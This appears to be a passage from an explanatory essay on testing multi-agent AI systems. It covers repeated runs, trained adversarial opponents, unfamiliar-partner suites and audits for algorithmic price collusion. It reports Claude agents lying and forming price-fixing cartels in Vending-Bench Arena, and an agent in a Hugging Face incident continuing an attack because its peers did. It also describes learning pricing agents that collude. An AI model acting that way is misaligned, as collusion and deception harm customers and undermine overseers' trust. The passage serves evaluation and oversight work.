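Anderson is right that these kinds of behaviour had been foreseen. But the list from Hammond and colleagues includes both too little cooperation and too much, which covers nearly any way a group of agents can go wrong, and it gives no dates or probabilities for most items. It works better as a checklist for testers than as a forecast that events could prove wrong. Hammond and colleagues were more specific about miscoordination, and thought it reasonable to expect less of it as models became better at communicating and reasoning about others. Anthropic's game-building experiment gives this mixed support. Copies of some newer models did clash less, but mainly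 because each kept to its own files.

### Longer and more varied runs

Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. In August 2026, Anderson found only two exceptions in the safety reports that accompany new models: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

Running agents together for longer is the most obvious way to improve testing, but a tester still can't tell from the end of a run whether its last phase would have continued. The hide-and-seek agents seemed to have stopped developing before they learned box surfing. Sanders and colleagues saw learning that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled.

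More runs help to find rare strategies. If a strategy appears in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a strategy doesn't appear in three runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it appears in no more than 63 per cent of runs. A thousand runs without it lower this limit to 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the strategy could still appear in 30 markets if firms used the same program in 10,000.

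These figures apply only to the conditions tested. Testers can vary the layout of an arena or the number of sellers, but they can't deliberately vary something they haven't thought of. Hammond and colleagues therefore also want studies of how well simulations match real use.

Test results can also go out of date when a developer changes a model's training. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena on business-specific training and on training to resist hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and most of the behaviour disappeared, although Andon Labs still found some price-fixing.

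### Opponents trained to find failures

Random variation is unlikely to expose a mistake that takes a hundred well-chosen moves to set up. The KataGo attack showed that training an opponent to win is a much better way to search for one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly tested pricing by calculating the best reply to each frozen seller, and found profitable ways of undercutting that tests with a single price cut had missed.

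Testing an agent by training an opponent against it requires a score that defines failure. In Go, the opponent is scored on whether it wins. In a market, an opponent rewarded for profit can find ways to exploit the seller being tested, but its score does not measure harm to customers. If the opponent earns the most by also keeping prices high, it will learn to do that, and a tester who looks only for exploited sellers will miss the harm to customers.

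The search also can't prove that an agent is safe. The defended Go programs resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones. Because the tested agent doesn't learn during the search, the search misses strategies that emerge only when both sides keep learning, such as the counterstrategies that the hiders and seekers developed in turn.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that work well together may fail when paired with unfamiliar agents. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, so that one moved right and the other left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed a sensible rule, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

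Melting Pot, a suite of games that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, turns this into a standard test. Developers train their agents in a game, then place them among unfamiliar agents that trained separately and measure how much reward their own agents receive. One of the games is a version of the shared orchard. The suite can expose agents that cooperate only with their training partners or that unfamiliar agents can easily exploit. But its designers chose and trained the unfamiliar agents, so it covers only the kinds of partner they thought of. These agents also no longer learn, so the suite doesn't test how developers' agents fare with partners that adapt to them.

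Such a test could be falsely reassuring for pricing programs. Those in Calvano and colleagues' study looked fairly competitive when they first met new rivals, but their profits soon recovered as they kept learning, which a test with learning switched off would miss.

Testers also need to include groups of identical agents. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. A test with varied partners might never produce this kind of agreement. Anderson argues that copies of a model are likely to fail together and recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from another family.

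### Audits of prices and pricing rules

An authority can also examine the prices a seller has charged. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline and colleagues propose a statistical test based on regret, using data that the seller's algorithm collects. A simplified version compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The table applies this version to the invented markets from the earlier explanation of pricing.

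| Seller | Profit earned | Profit at the best single price | Missed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either seller when both price low | 5 | 5 | None |
| Either seller when both price high | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| Slow seller with a faster rival | 27.4 | 27.9 | 1.6% |
| Learner facing a rival with random prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| The rival with random prices | 0.125 | Almost 0.5 | Almost 300% |

Two sellers that both charge high prices fail the test, whether they learned to punish undercutting or never discovered that undercutting is profitable. An authority could therefore act without settling the dispute over what Q-learning sellers have learned.

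The slow seller would probably pass the test because any practical test has to allow for small errors, even though both firms in that market charge more than the competitive price. The learner passes perfectly while its customers pay far above cost, so the authority would have to audit its rival as well. The test also requires knowing what a seller would have earned at other prices, and a seller that never changes its price provides little evidence of this. Hartline and colleagues respond that a well-behaved algorithm can be modified to collect enough data to pass.

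Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, object that such audits detect collusion without preventing it. They instead examine the pricing rule during training, comparing a seller's behaviour after its rival keeps to the high price with its behaviour after the rival departs from it. If there are two prices, and the seller charges the high one 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, the distance between the two responses is 0.7. They prove that in any two-player equilibrium sustained by punishment, this distance must be at least a minimum set by the payoffs and the discount factor. When they penalised the distance during training, Q-learning sellers colluded much less.

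A large distance doesn't prove collusion, because a seller may follow a price cut because doing so is profitable. The guarantee also covers only prices that rest on a full equilibrium of credible threats. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that colluding Q-learning sellers have reached such an equilibrium, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in their audit that almost no pair had. The measure would also miss sellers like the most profitable ones in Frick's experiments, whose distance would be close to zero because they charged high prices whatever their rivals did.
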